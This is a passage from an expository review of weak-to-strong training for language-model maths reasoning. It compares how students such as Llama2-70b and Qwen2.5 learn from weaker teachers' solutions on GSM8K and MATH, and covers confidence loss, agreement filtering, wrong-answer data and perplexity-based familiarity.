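In each row, both students trained on the same number of examples, with the same difficulty and the same final answers, including the wrong ones. These factors can't explain the 16-point difference, so the cause must be in the text leading up to the answer.

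The two students differ mostly because training on the weak text lowered accuracy. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the own-text student scored less than 3 points above its prompted accuracy, while the weak-text student scored almost 14 points below it. Training a model on solutions it already tends to write changes it little, so the own-text student mostly kept its original accuracy.

A second round of training suggests that the solutions can do harm even when a small model didn't write them. Yang and colleagues had the two trained students solve the questions again, kept the answers on which they agreed, and trained fresh copies of Llama2-70b on each set. Both sets now came from versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, one of which had been trained on Gemma-2b's solutions. The copy trained on that version's output scored 45.03 percent and the other scored 60.12 percent, still a gap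 of 15 points. The larger model had learned whatever was wrong with Gemma-2b's text and reproduced it in its own solutions.

With Mistral-7b as the teacher, there was no gap in either round. So a model doesn't always learn better from its own text than from a weaker model's. The gap shrank as the teacher improved, although three teachers are too few to establish a trend.

The evidence from MATH is too limited to show much. The own-text student solved two more problems than the weak-text student with Gemma-2b as the teacher, five more with Llama2-7b and 16 more with Mistral-7b. Even the 16-problem gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, and this time the largest gap came with the best teacher, Mistral-7b. The students had only 448 training examples with Gemma-2b as the teacher and 584 with Mistral-7b.

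### Were the weak model's steps worse?

Faulty working can still lead to the right answer, as it did in some of Llama2-7b's solutions. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) describe a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that had to count the possible programmes of four courses. It counted some combinations twice but still arrived at the correct total, 9. The researchers read ten of this model's solutions that had correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed.

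If Gemma-2b's text contained many more such flaws than Llama2-70b's, that could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the working in up to 1,000 solutions of each kind for errors. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Teacher | Weak text | Strong model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7b | 80.1 | 77.9 |

For Gemma-2b, the difference in the share of flawless solutions is 0.7 points. With 1,000 solutions of each kind, the standard error is about 2 points, so the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 5. About 88 percent of the agreed solutions had the right final answer, and the student trained on them scored 42.91 percent, while the student trained only on correct-answer solutions scored 46.40 percent. Removing the remaining wrong answers was therefore associated with a gain of about 3.5 points,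 so a difference of one or even five points in the share of flawless solutions can hardly account for a 16-point difference in score.

Llama2-7b's own text was 4 points more accurate, a difference of about two standard errors. Better steps may have contributed to the 8-point lead of the student trained on it.

However, the measure doesn't distinguish a solution with one slip from one that is wrong throughout, or show whether the mistakes follow a pattern the student could learn. GPT-4o may also have passed solutions that leave out necessary steps, because an omission isn't a false statement.

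Wrong steps may still do harm. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write deliberately bad solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions from the same model that reached the correct answer, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each mixture.

| Share of deliberately flawed solutions | Student's best accuracy on MATH-500 | Loss at the start of training |
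|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

The starting loss hardly changed, so the bad solutions were about as easy for the student to predict as the good ones. Accuracy still fell by 15 points, to below the model's zero-shot score of 12 percent before training. Bad reasoning therefore hurt the student even when the text was fluent and familiar. Yang and colleagues' two kinds of text differed far less in accuracy than these mixtures did.

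### Text the student might have written itself

Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn better from solutions close to what they would write themselves. They say this would explain why the strong model learned better from its own text even though the steps were less accurate, but that pattern doesn't appear in their figures. On GSM8K, the strong model's own text had less accurate steps only with Mistral-7b, and there the model didn't learn better from it.

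They cite *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) for the idea itself. That paper measures how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, $\exp(L_{\text{seq}}/T)$, where $L_{\text{seq}}$ is the model's loss on the whole solution and $T$ is the solution's length in tokens.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training pushes up the score of each target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore gets nine times the push of one with a probability of 0.9. This means unfamiliar text changes the model more, and some of that change may teach it to imitate phrasing rather than do mathematics.

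Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer maths questions and paraphrase its answers. They sorted the versions into a low-perplexity (familiar) set and a high-perplexity (unfamiliar) set, and trained the same model on each. With 1,000 algebra questions from MATH, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 30.3 percent after training on the familiar versions (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1 percent after training on the unfamiliar ones (4.66). They repeated this with Claude 3.5 as the writer, with Llama2-13b-chat as the student, and on GSM8K. Training on the familiar versions gave higher scores in all eight maths comparisons, by between 1.6 and 10.7 points. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis that unfamiliar wording does harm, provided that the paraphrases kept the full reasoning.

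Their experiments also show that training on entirely correct text can lower a model's score. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 41.3 percent on GSM8K before training and 26.4 percent after training on 1,000 human-written solutions to the algebra questions. Training on GPT-4's solutions to the same questions raised its score to 55.3 percent.

Later work gives the idea qualified support. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reword human-written MATH solutions without adding detail. Training on the reworded versions raised a 9-billion-parameter student's best score from 30 to 37 percent and a 2-billion-parameter student's from 17 to 20 percent. But the rewording lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, far less than in Ren and colleagues' work. Either a small change in perplexity can matter a great deal, or the rewording improved the solutions in some way that perplexity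 doesn't capture. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is only an indirect measure.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, controlled for correctness more strictly. They kept only the questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly, then trained Qwen2.5 students on each teacher's solutions. More accurate teachers didn't consistently produce more accurate students. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports large differences between 55 teacher-student pairings on one set of 5,000 problems, which also suggests that a text can suit one student and not another. Most of this research is about strong teachers and smaller students, so it can support the weak-to-strong case only by analogy.

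In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues picked one correct answer per question from a pool written by 30 teachers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 89.38 percent on GSM8K when trained on answers that their own measure rated as easy for the student to learn, and 20.60 percent when they picked answers by perplexity. They tried favouring both high and low perplexity, and the ranking that ​produced the low score ran almost exactly opposite to the size of the change that each answer would make to the student's weights. This suggests that the ranking favoured the least familiar answers, in which case the low score supports the familiarity hypothesis.

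Perplexity also reflects both linguistic form, such as tone, sentence structure and layout, and how surprising the ideas are, which *SCAR* (2024), a study of how to select training responses, treats separately. An unfamiliar idea may be what the student needs. According to *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), low student loss is a useful guide when a teacher is restating the problem, but using it to choose reasoning steps degrades training because it discards valuable steps that are new to the student. With a weak teacher, however, a surprising step is more likely to be a mistake.

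Llama2-70b can learn from text it wouldn't have written. Its best supervised score on GSM8K, the strong ceiling of 71.95 percent, came from training on reference solutions, about half of them from the original human-written dataset. On MATH, it scored 17.8 percent after training on 6,000 human-written solutions, while none of the students trained on its own text passed 15.6 percent. This isn't a fair test of wording, because the reference solutions also covered more questions, including harder ones. But it does show that unfamiliar wording needn't prevent a model from learning when the solutions are correct and complete.

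### Short solutions and formatting

Gemma-2b's solutions may have been too short. In the roommates problem, the weak solution is a single sum followed by the answer, while the strong model, in its later solutions, first doubles Bob's number and then adds five. A student trained on one-line solutions would tend to write them on the test too, and would then have to do in one step what it could otherwise do in several. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that a model loses most of its accuracy on GSM8K when it gives no working.

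This would look much like unfamiliar wording, because perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose five tokens in a solution have a probability of 0.1 each and the rest have a probability of 0.9. A 10-token solution would have a perplexity of about 3.3, while one that spells out the same reasoning in 40 tokens would have a perplexity of about 1.5. The longer version counts as far more familiar, although the five difficult tokens are just as hard to predict.

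Ren and colleagues tested whether extra detail explains their results and found that it doesn't. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 30.2 percent accuracy in algebra after training on GPT-4's ordinary solutions, which averaged about 330 tokens, but only 23.9 percent with more detailed step-by-step versions, which averaged about 450. In another experiment, GPT-4 corrected the student's own attempts with as few changes as possible. These solutions were about a fifth shorter than GPT-4's ordinary ones and led to slightly higher accuracy, at 31.4 percent. Padding a full solution therefore didn't help, but all of these texts showed their working, so the experiments didn't test cutting a solution down to one line.

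Formatting is a less likely cause of the 16-point gap, though Yang and colleagues mention it as a possibility. The strong model wrote its own text with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples, so the two kinds of text probably had much the same layout and stated the answer in much the same way.

Any of these explanations also has to account for why only Mistral-7b's text worked as well for training as the strong model's own. All three teachers had trained on the same reference solutions, so they should have learned similar wording, length and layout. If familiarity were all that mattered, Llama2-7b's text might have worked best, since Llama2-7b belongs to the student's model family.

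The difference may come from the questions that survived the agreement filter. If the teachers were as accurate on the training questions as on the test, Gemma-2b contributed at most about 2,000 agreed questions and Mistral-7b at most about 4,500. Gemma-2b's would be mostly easy questions that need only a step or two, and a student could learn from them to keep its solutions short. Mistral-7b's would include more problems that need longer solutions. Llama2-70b's own text might spell out the steps even on easy questions, which would avoid the problem. This explanation fits the GSM8K results, but so would a hidden pattern in Gemma-2b's mistakes, and it remains a guess until someone compares the lengths of the solutions.

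## When does training on a weak model's reasoning succeed?

Training on a weak model's reasoning works best when the weak model writes out its reasoning in full and gets a fair share of answers right, and when the strong model has ability that a plain prompt doesn't bring out. Most of the experiments in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* met all three conditions, so it is hard to tell from that paper alone which of them matter. Other work from 2024 to 2026 helps separate their effects.

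### Small teachers that had learned to reason

In the main experiments, all teachers and students were Qwen2.5 models. The teachers had gone through reinforcement learning on problems from the MATH dataset. Each teacher wrote one solution, of up to 4,096 tokens, to every MATH training question at difficulty levels 3 to 5. The researchers then fine-tuned all of each student's weights on those solutions. In the basic version, naive fine-tuning, they kept every solution, right or wrong. In another version, they used the answer key to keep only the solutions with correct final answers.

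The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. The last column is the same student after reinforcement learning of its own.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | Trained on all solutions | Trained on correct answers only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (maths version) | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 7B (maths version) | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
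| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| 14B | 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B | 7B | 77.8 | 60.4 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| 32B | 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

Even without filtering, all seven students beat their teachers on this test, and six beat their own earlier scores. The 7B student with the 1.5B teacher gained 11.0 points (3.7 standard errors) over its earlier score and finished 12.2 points above its teacher. None of the naive students in the 2024 experiments clearly beat its teacher on MATH.

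The paper's best-known figures are larger than this. Its abstract reports that students recover close to 94 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and its introduction reports an improvement of 18.8 points on MATH. Both figures come from the 7B student with the 1.5B teacher and depend on the answer key. Without filtering, the student recovered 58 percent of the gain. The 18.8 points are the student's improvement over its own starting score, and its lead over the teacher was 20.0 points.

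The researchers also fine-tuned the students on LIMO, a curated set of high-quality reasoning. This raised the 7B student to 70.4 percent, slightly less than the 1.5B teacher's unfiltered solutions did. The two larger students did better with LIMO, reaching about 75 percent with it and 70 percent with the 1.5B teacher's solutions.

Two features of the design probably make the gains look bigger than they would be in the usual procedure. First, the researchers used the training questions chosen by the teachers' developers, and they describe no split between questions for training the teachers and questions for the teachers to label. The teachers had therefore probably been trained on many of the questions they later labelled, which would make their solutions more accurate than their test scores suggest.

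The other is the starting scores, which were between 60 and 62 percent for all three untrained students, although the largest has more than four times as many parameters as the smallest. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.8 percent on the same test for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions, which is higher than any score in the table. The two papers tested their models differently, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful, but the 32B student clearly had a lot of ability that the zero-shot prompt didn't bring out. Weak demonstrations in the prompt might have brought out some of it without training, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

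### Does the teacher's reasoning matter more than its accuracy?

The researchers repeated the experiment with base Qwen2.5 teachers, which had not gone through reinforcement learning. On four tests, students of the reasoning teachers consistently did better than students of the base teachers, and increasing the base teacher's size from 1.5B to 32B parameters brought no meaningful improvement. The researchers conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy.

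Their most informative comparison is between the 1.5B reasoning teacher and the 32B base teacher, with the 7B maths model as the student in both cases. Scores are percentages.

| Test | 1.5B reasoning teacher | Its student | 32B base teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Minerva (university science and maths) | 21.3 | 37.5 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| AMC | 27.5 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 |

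The small teacher was no more accurate than the large one on any of these tests, but its student scored higher on all of them. The size of the advantage is uncertain. It is 4.0 points, or 1.4 standard errors, on MATH-500 and five questions out of 40 on AMC. The evidence is strongest on Minerva, where the advantage is a little over two standard errors. The results go in the same direction on all three tests and across the range of teacher sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

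It is less clear that reasoning structure is the cause. Reinforcement learning also makes a model more accurate on the questions it practises. If the 1.5B teacher had already seen the training questions, its solutions may have been correct more often than the base teacher's.

Base models also have odd behaviors that training removes. In one example in the paper's appendix, an untrained student answered a counting problem by writing a short Python program and, with no way to run it, making up the output. If the 32B base teacher often did this, its solutions would have been poor training data for reasons mostly unrelated to how well it could reason.

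Even so, the base teacher's solutions raised the student from 60.2 to 67.2 percent on MATH-500, a gain of seven points, compared with 11 from the reasoning teacher. The base teacher had not been trained to reason, and although it was much larger, it scored about the same on the test. A good part of this success seems to come from the student.

### What can a wrong solution teach?

To find out whether correct answers are necessary, the researchers trained some students only on solutions with wrong final answers and others only on solutions with correct ones. With a 1.5B teacher, the student trained on wrong-answer solutions scored 70.2 percent on MATH-500, and the student trained on correct-answer solutions scored 79.0 percent. The scores were 78.2 and 80.8 percent with a 7B teacher, and 83.2 and 83.8 percent with a 14B teacher. All six students did far better than the untrained models.

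The researchers sum this up as "Wrong Yet Helpful", but wrong answers still lowered the student's score when the teacher was weak. With the 1.5B teacher, the two kinds of training differed by 8.8 points, or 3.2 standard errors. The researchers don't report a student trained only on the 0.5B teacher's solutions with wrong answers, but removing those solutions from the training data raised the student's score by 17.2 points. Yang and colleagues saw almost exactly the same gain on GSM8K when they removed solutions with wrong answers from Gemma-2b's output.

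Solutions were sorted into the two sets only by whether their final answers were correct. The paper doesn't describe matching the sets for size or difficulty, and they must have differed in both. If the 14B teacher was as accurate on the training questions as on the test, it produced about four correct solutions for every wrong one, and the wrong ones would have come mostly from harder questions. A student trained only on wrong solutions would then have received fewer updates, which might limit the damage, but it would also have seen harder questions, which might be useful in themselves.

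Reasoning that is almost entirely correct can also lead to a wrong answer. One problem in the appendix reduces to finding the last digit of $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$. The weak teacher set up this sum correctly but gave the last digit of $5^{10}$ as 0 instead of 5, so its final answer was also 0 instead of 5. It got the last digits of the other nine terms right. A student trained on many solutions like this would see the right method every time, with errors in different places.

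Li and colleagues tested the effect of correctness more carefully, though their teacher was stronger than the student. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for long reasoning, wrote solutions in which it tried approaches, checked them and sometimes went back. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions that reached the correct answer, and trained fresh copies on altered versions. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and the average across four maths tests.

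| Training data | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 84.8 | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions, unaltered | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| The same number of solutions with wrong answers | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 81.8 | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 79.2 | 49.5 |
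| Extra steps inserted throughout | 77.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of long reasoning matters and the content of the individual steps has little effect. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered scores by only 3.2 points on average, and three questions on AIME 2024, a competition test with 30 problems, account for 2.5 of those points. Shuffling, deleting or inserting steps lowered scores much more.

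Training averages out random errors, so the results with corrupted digits don't show that content is unimportant. If 70 percent of digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37 percent of the time (30 percent left alone, plus 7 percent replaced with the same digit by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, so the student has nothing to learn from and accuracy collapses. The results follow this pattern closely, though not exactly, because the digits earlier in a solution are corrupted too.

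A weak model that often ignores the word "twice" makes a different kind of mistake. Neither paper tested that kind separately, but they do show that a wrong final answer is a poor measure of how harmful a solution is to train on.

The row with deleted steps is the most relevant to the 2024 failures. Those students trained on a complete and correct write-up of each answer, with the exploration that led to it removed, and did worse than the untrained model, by 5.6 points (2.3 standard errors) on MATH-500. Short, tidy solutions can therefore make a capable student worse even when they contain no errors, which supports the suspicion that Gemma-2b's solutions did harm partly because they were brief.

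However, a student can learn to write long answers that sound careful without becoming more accurate. When Li and colleagues deleted 67 percent of the steps, the student's answers became nine times as long as the untrained model's and used phrases such as "wait" 45 times as often, but its average accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

### Making up for quality with quantity

A weak teacher takes little compute to run, so it can generate several solutions to each question. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared solutions from Gemma2-9B with solutions from Gemma2-27B, which takes about three times as much compute to run. With the same compute budget, they could generate 30 solutions per question with the smaller model or 10 with the larger one (three or one on a smaller budget). They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and trained Gemma2-27B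 on the rest.

On MATH, the strong model did better when trained on the weak model's solutions than on its own, by 5.8 percent with the small budget and 4.3 percent with the large one. On GSM8K, the advantage was under 2 percent. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 52 percent accuracy would count as 4 percent. They compare two sources of training data and don't show whether the student beats its teacher.

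The weak model had the advantage because its extra attempts solved more of the questions and produced more distinct solutions to each. When both models supplied only one solution per question, the strong model's solutions were better training data, which fits the familiar-wording hypothesis. The main result suggests that enough correct and varied solutions can outweigh unfamiliar wording, at least between models of the same family.

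The weak model's surviving solutions had faulty reasoning more often than the strong model's, but this didn't seem to carry over to the models trained on them. When Gemini-1.5-Pro judged their work, models trained on the weak model's solutions reached right answers by wrong reasoning about as rarely as those trained on the strong model's.

These results depend on using an answer key to filter the solutions. When Bansal and colleagues dropped the filter, more than 65 percent of the solutions from both models were wrong, and the strong model learned slightly more from its own solutions than from the weak model's. Using a language model as a judge cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25 percent but didn't restore the weak model's advantage.

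### What the student has to bring

In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own solutions instead of imitating a weak model's text, which gives another way to see how much depends on the student. The supervision can still be poor. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested training sets of as few as eight problems, answer keys with up to 90 percent of the answers wrong, and proxy rewards computed from the model's own outputs without an answer key.

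Qwen models coped with all three on maths and science, but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. Llama models mostly didn't cope. With eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving on its training problems for about 300 updates and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its highest reward after 55 updates and gained 10.8 points. The two gains aren't fully comparable, because the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and so had less to gain from learning the format. When half or more of the answers in the answer key were wrong, Llama's scores on new maths problems fell while its training reward hardly changed, so it seems to have memorized the wrong answers.

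Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what they call reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which a model's intermediate steps logically support its final answer. Training rewards a model for right answers even when its steps don't justify them, so it reinforces those answers without improving the model's method. The Llama models produced more diverse outputs than Qwen but still generalized worse.

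This explains why Llama needed fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could work. Rahman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions, with either explicit reasoning or final solutions alone. The models trained on explicit reasoning gave more faithful solutions, learned for longer before their reward levelled off, and generalized under all three kinds of poor supervision. The models trained only on final solutions failed. Further pretraining on maths text strengthened the effect but couldn't replace the reasoning examples. These results came from a Llama model, so a habit of explicit reasoning can help outside the Qwen family too.

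Earlier studies have reported that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, and that methods that succeed with one model family often fail with another. This is a reason to be cautious about the Qwen students' results. If almost any training on maths can improve a model, its improvement is weak evidence of its teacher's quality.

Some theory also supports the importance of pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model in which the truth is a single direction in a high-dimensional space and the student learns by adjusting its own direction. Pretraining gives the student a better starting direction. A random one is almost at right angles to the truth, and a student that starts there can't learn a hard task even from correct labels.

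Suppose the student has started close enough and is now at distance $D$ from the truth. Training on the weak labels then pulls it towards the truth with a strength of at least

$$\mu D^2 - \phi D$$

where $\mu$ depends on the task and $\phi$ is a limit on how far the teacher's errors can distort the training. This is positive only when $D$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. The student is therefore sure to improve at first, but once it comes within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth, the teacher's bias can cancel the pull. If $\mu$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.2, for example, the guarantee runs out at a distance of 0.2. A better teacher moves that point closer to the truth, and better pretraining makes it more likely that the student starts near enough to benefit. The proof guarantees success only within a few degrees of the truth, although in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

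The same paper tested hundreds of checkpoints, or saved stages of pretraining, from the Pythia and OLMo model families. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their weak teachers, but the results changed fairly abruptly, and students from later checkpoints succeeded. Students also tended to do better the more their models represented concepts as simple directions in their activations, which fits the salience account that Burns and colleagues proposed. But nearly everything about a model improves during pretraining, so we can't conclude from this correlation that these representations cause the success. The researchers also acknowledge other theoretical work finding that, under particular assumptions, students can beat their teachers without any pretraining.

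### Why these students succeeded where the earlier ones failed

The main failures and the main successes used the same source of questions, but almost everything else changed between 2024 and 2025.

| | Yang and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5 experiments, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 4–14% | 32–81% |
| Teacher's training | Imitating reference solutions | Reinforcement learning |
| Student before training | 11–13%, with weak demonstrations | 60–62%, zero-shot |
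| Teacher and student in the same family | One pairing of three | All pairings |
| Weights trained | A low-rank correction | All |
| Passes through the data | Three | Five or ten (the paper gives both) |
| Labels | One written solution per question | One written solution per question |

The successes weaken several of the proposed reasons for failure. Hard labels can't be enough to make the training fail, since the Qwen students also had only hard labels. A long training run can't be enough either, since the Qwen students made more passes through their data. Low-rank training also looks harmless. With the same 7,000 solutions from QwQ, Li and colleagues' student scored 86.6 percent on MATH-500 after low-rank training and 87.8 percent after full training.

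Training can also succeed despite accumulating errors. After training with the 1.5B teacher, the 7B student's average answer on AMC grew from 883 to 1,546 tokens, but its accuracy rose. The student trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1,122 tokens. The extra length suggests that much of the gain came from activating a habit of working problems through, as the paper's account would predict.

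The effect of unfamiliar wording is harder to judge, because the Qwen students were fine-tuned only on text from other Qwen models. Llama2-70b was also fine-tuned on text from its own family, generated by Llama2-7b, and still did poorly on MATH, so familiar wording isn't enough. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, since Li and colleagues' student reached 90.8 percent on MATH-500 after training on 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model from another developer. However, DeepSeek-R1 is a very strong teacher, and a weak teacher's solutions might not make up for unfamiliar wording.

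Wrong answers harmed students in both sets of experiments. In the Qwen study, the 0.5B teacher was the least accurate, and it was the only one whose unfiltered solutions left a student below its own starting score on MATH-500. But the damage in that study was much smaller than in the 2024 experiments. Before training, Llama2-70b with weak demonstrations led Gemma-2b by 31 points on GSM8K. After naive fine-tuning it led by 4, so it kept about 13 percent of its lead. The 7B Qwen student started 28 points ahead of its 0.5B teacher on MATH-500 and finished 20 ahead, keeping about 70 percent.

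Those two teachers were about equally inaccurate on their own tests, at 25 and 32 percent, so label accuracy is unlikely to explain the large difference. The remaining possible explanations are the 0.5B teacher's training in reasoning and the Qwen student's extra maths pretraining. The seven-point gain from the base teacher supports the pretraining explanation, while Li and colleagues' results with deleted steps and Rahman and colleagues' results with Llama models support the reasoning explanation.

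## What works better when no correct answers are available?

Without an answer key, maths performance improves most when the strong model writes its own training solutions. The weak model's solutions then serve as prompt examples, as a check on final answers, or as mistakes to avoid. For classification, changing the loss function is sometimes enough.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to stop a student from fitting its teacher's errors. It gives the student two targets, the teacher's label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no:

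$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $f(x)$ and $f_w(x)$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to the positive class. The rounded prediction $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the teacher's labels. It then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

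Minimizing this loss is equivalent to training on a blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose a film review is positive, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student keeps its answer. A student can keep a wrong answer in the same way when the teacher is right, so the method works only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

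The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, which stops the student from confidently giving every example the same class.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It also did better than prompting with weakly labelled examples, which naive fine-tuning had not done with the largest students. In a few cases, the student's predictions matched the true classes more often than they matched the teacher's labels it had trained on.

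The benefit of the confidence loss depends on a large gap between the models. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with naive fine-tuning, and EleutherAI found no significant advantage for an 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss can fail even in classification. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a PGR of −10.76 percent for it on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

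The confidence term is hard to apply to worked solutions because there is no short list of classes to round the student's prediction to, and the balancing step is practical only with few classes. Applying the term token by token would also reinforce some mistakes. In the roommates problem, once the weak solution has reached "10 + 5 =", a good student's most probable next token is 15, and the term would push the student further towards the wrong answer. The term could help only at the start of the sum, where the student might prefer to double Bob's number.

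Another option is to discard labels that the teacher is unsure about. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of labels in each class with the highest teacher confidence. This helped when label accuracy was around 60 percent but stopped helping once it reached 70 or 80 percent. They saw the same pattern in chess. Many teacher models are well below 60 percent accuracy in maths, so some kind of filter looks promising there.

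### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

In the first stage of their method, Yang and colleagues applied the agreement filter. They prompted the strong model with four of the weak model's solutions and kept only the questions on which both models reached the same final answer. They then fine-tuned three copies of the strong model: one on the weak model's solutions to those questions, one on the strong model's own solutions, and one on both. On GSM8K they ran a second round, in which the first two fine-tuned copies replaced the two original models.

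Agreement is informative because there are many ways to be wrong. Gemma-2b scored 25.17 percent on GSM8K, and the prompted Llama2-70b scored 56.48. If they had the same accuracies on the training questions, and their successes were independent, both would be right on

$$0.2517 \times 0.5648 \approx 0.142$$

or about 14 percent of questions. Yang and colleagues report that 87.97 percent of the agreed answers were right. The models must therefore have agreed on $0.142 / 0.8797 \approx 0.162$ of the questions, including about 2 percent on which they gave the same wrong answer. The filter would keep about 1,130 of the 7,000 questions, with wrong answers to roughly 140 of them.

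The two models' successes are unlikely to be independent, because a question that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. At the other extreme, if Llama2-70b solved every question that Gemma-2b solves, both would be right on 25 percent of questions and share a wrong answer on about 3.4 percent. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independence.

The filter can't catch a mistake that both models make. If both skip the word "twice", both answer 15 and the wrong solutions stay in the training set. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 33 percent of questions, and the reported accuracy implies that they gave the same wrong answer to only about 6 percent of those. If they had given the same wrong answer to half of those questions, fewer than half of the answers that passed the filter would be right. Shared errors are also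 likely to be systematic, which makes them the most harmful kind to keep. The procedure could also create shared errors, because the strong model is shown four of the weak model's solutions before it answers.

Filtering by agreement is also less reliable on hard questions. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer on 2 percent of questions. If both are right on 14 percent, 88 percent of the agreed answers are correct, but if both are right on only 2 percent, only half are. Agreement was much less reliable on MATH than on GSM8K. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, only 46.11 percent of the agreed answers were right, though this is still far above Llama2-7b's own test accuracy of 4.40 percent.

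### How much does the filter add?

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from replacing the weak model's text. The table gives Llama2-70b's accuracy in percent. In the third and fourth columns, Llama2-70b trained on solutions it wrote itself when prompted with the weak model's demonstrations.

| Teacher | Naive fine-tuning | Own solutions, unfiltered | Own solutions, filtered | Best after two rounds |
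|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 29.04 | 58.61 | 59.21 | 60.12 |
| Llama2-7b | 42.38 | 59.14 | 61.71 | 63.76 |
| Mistral-7b | 61.33 | 62.32 | 65.43 | 68.39 |

With Gemma-2b as the teacher, training on the strong model's own solutions instead of the teacher's added almost 30 points, and filtering them added another 0.6. The filter added more with the other two teachers, but the largest gain, 3.1 points, is only about 1.7 standard errors. The filter matters much more when training on the weak model's text, where it added almost 14 points for Gemma-2b's student.

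The best scores correspond to PGRs of 71 to 79 percent, comparable with the best results from the confidence loss. However, the last column shows the most accurate student, chosen using test answers that nobody would have in the situation these experiments represent. The improvement over prompting is also modest. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, it was 3.6 points, or 1.9 standard errors. When Yang and colleagues raised prompted accuracy to 64.06 percent by choosing better demonstrations, filtering and fine-tuning added only 0.7 points more.

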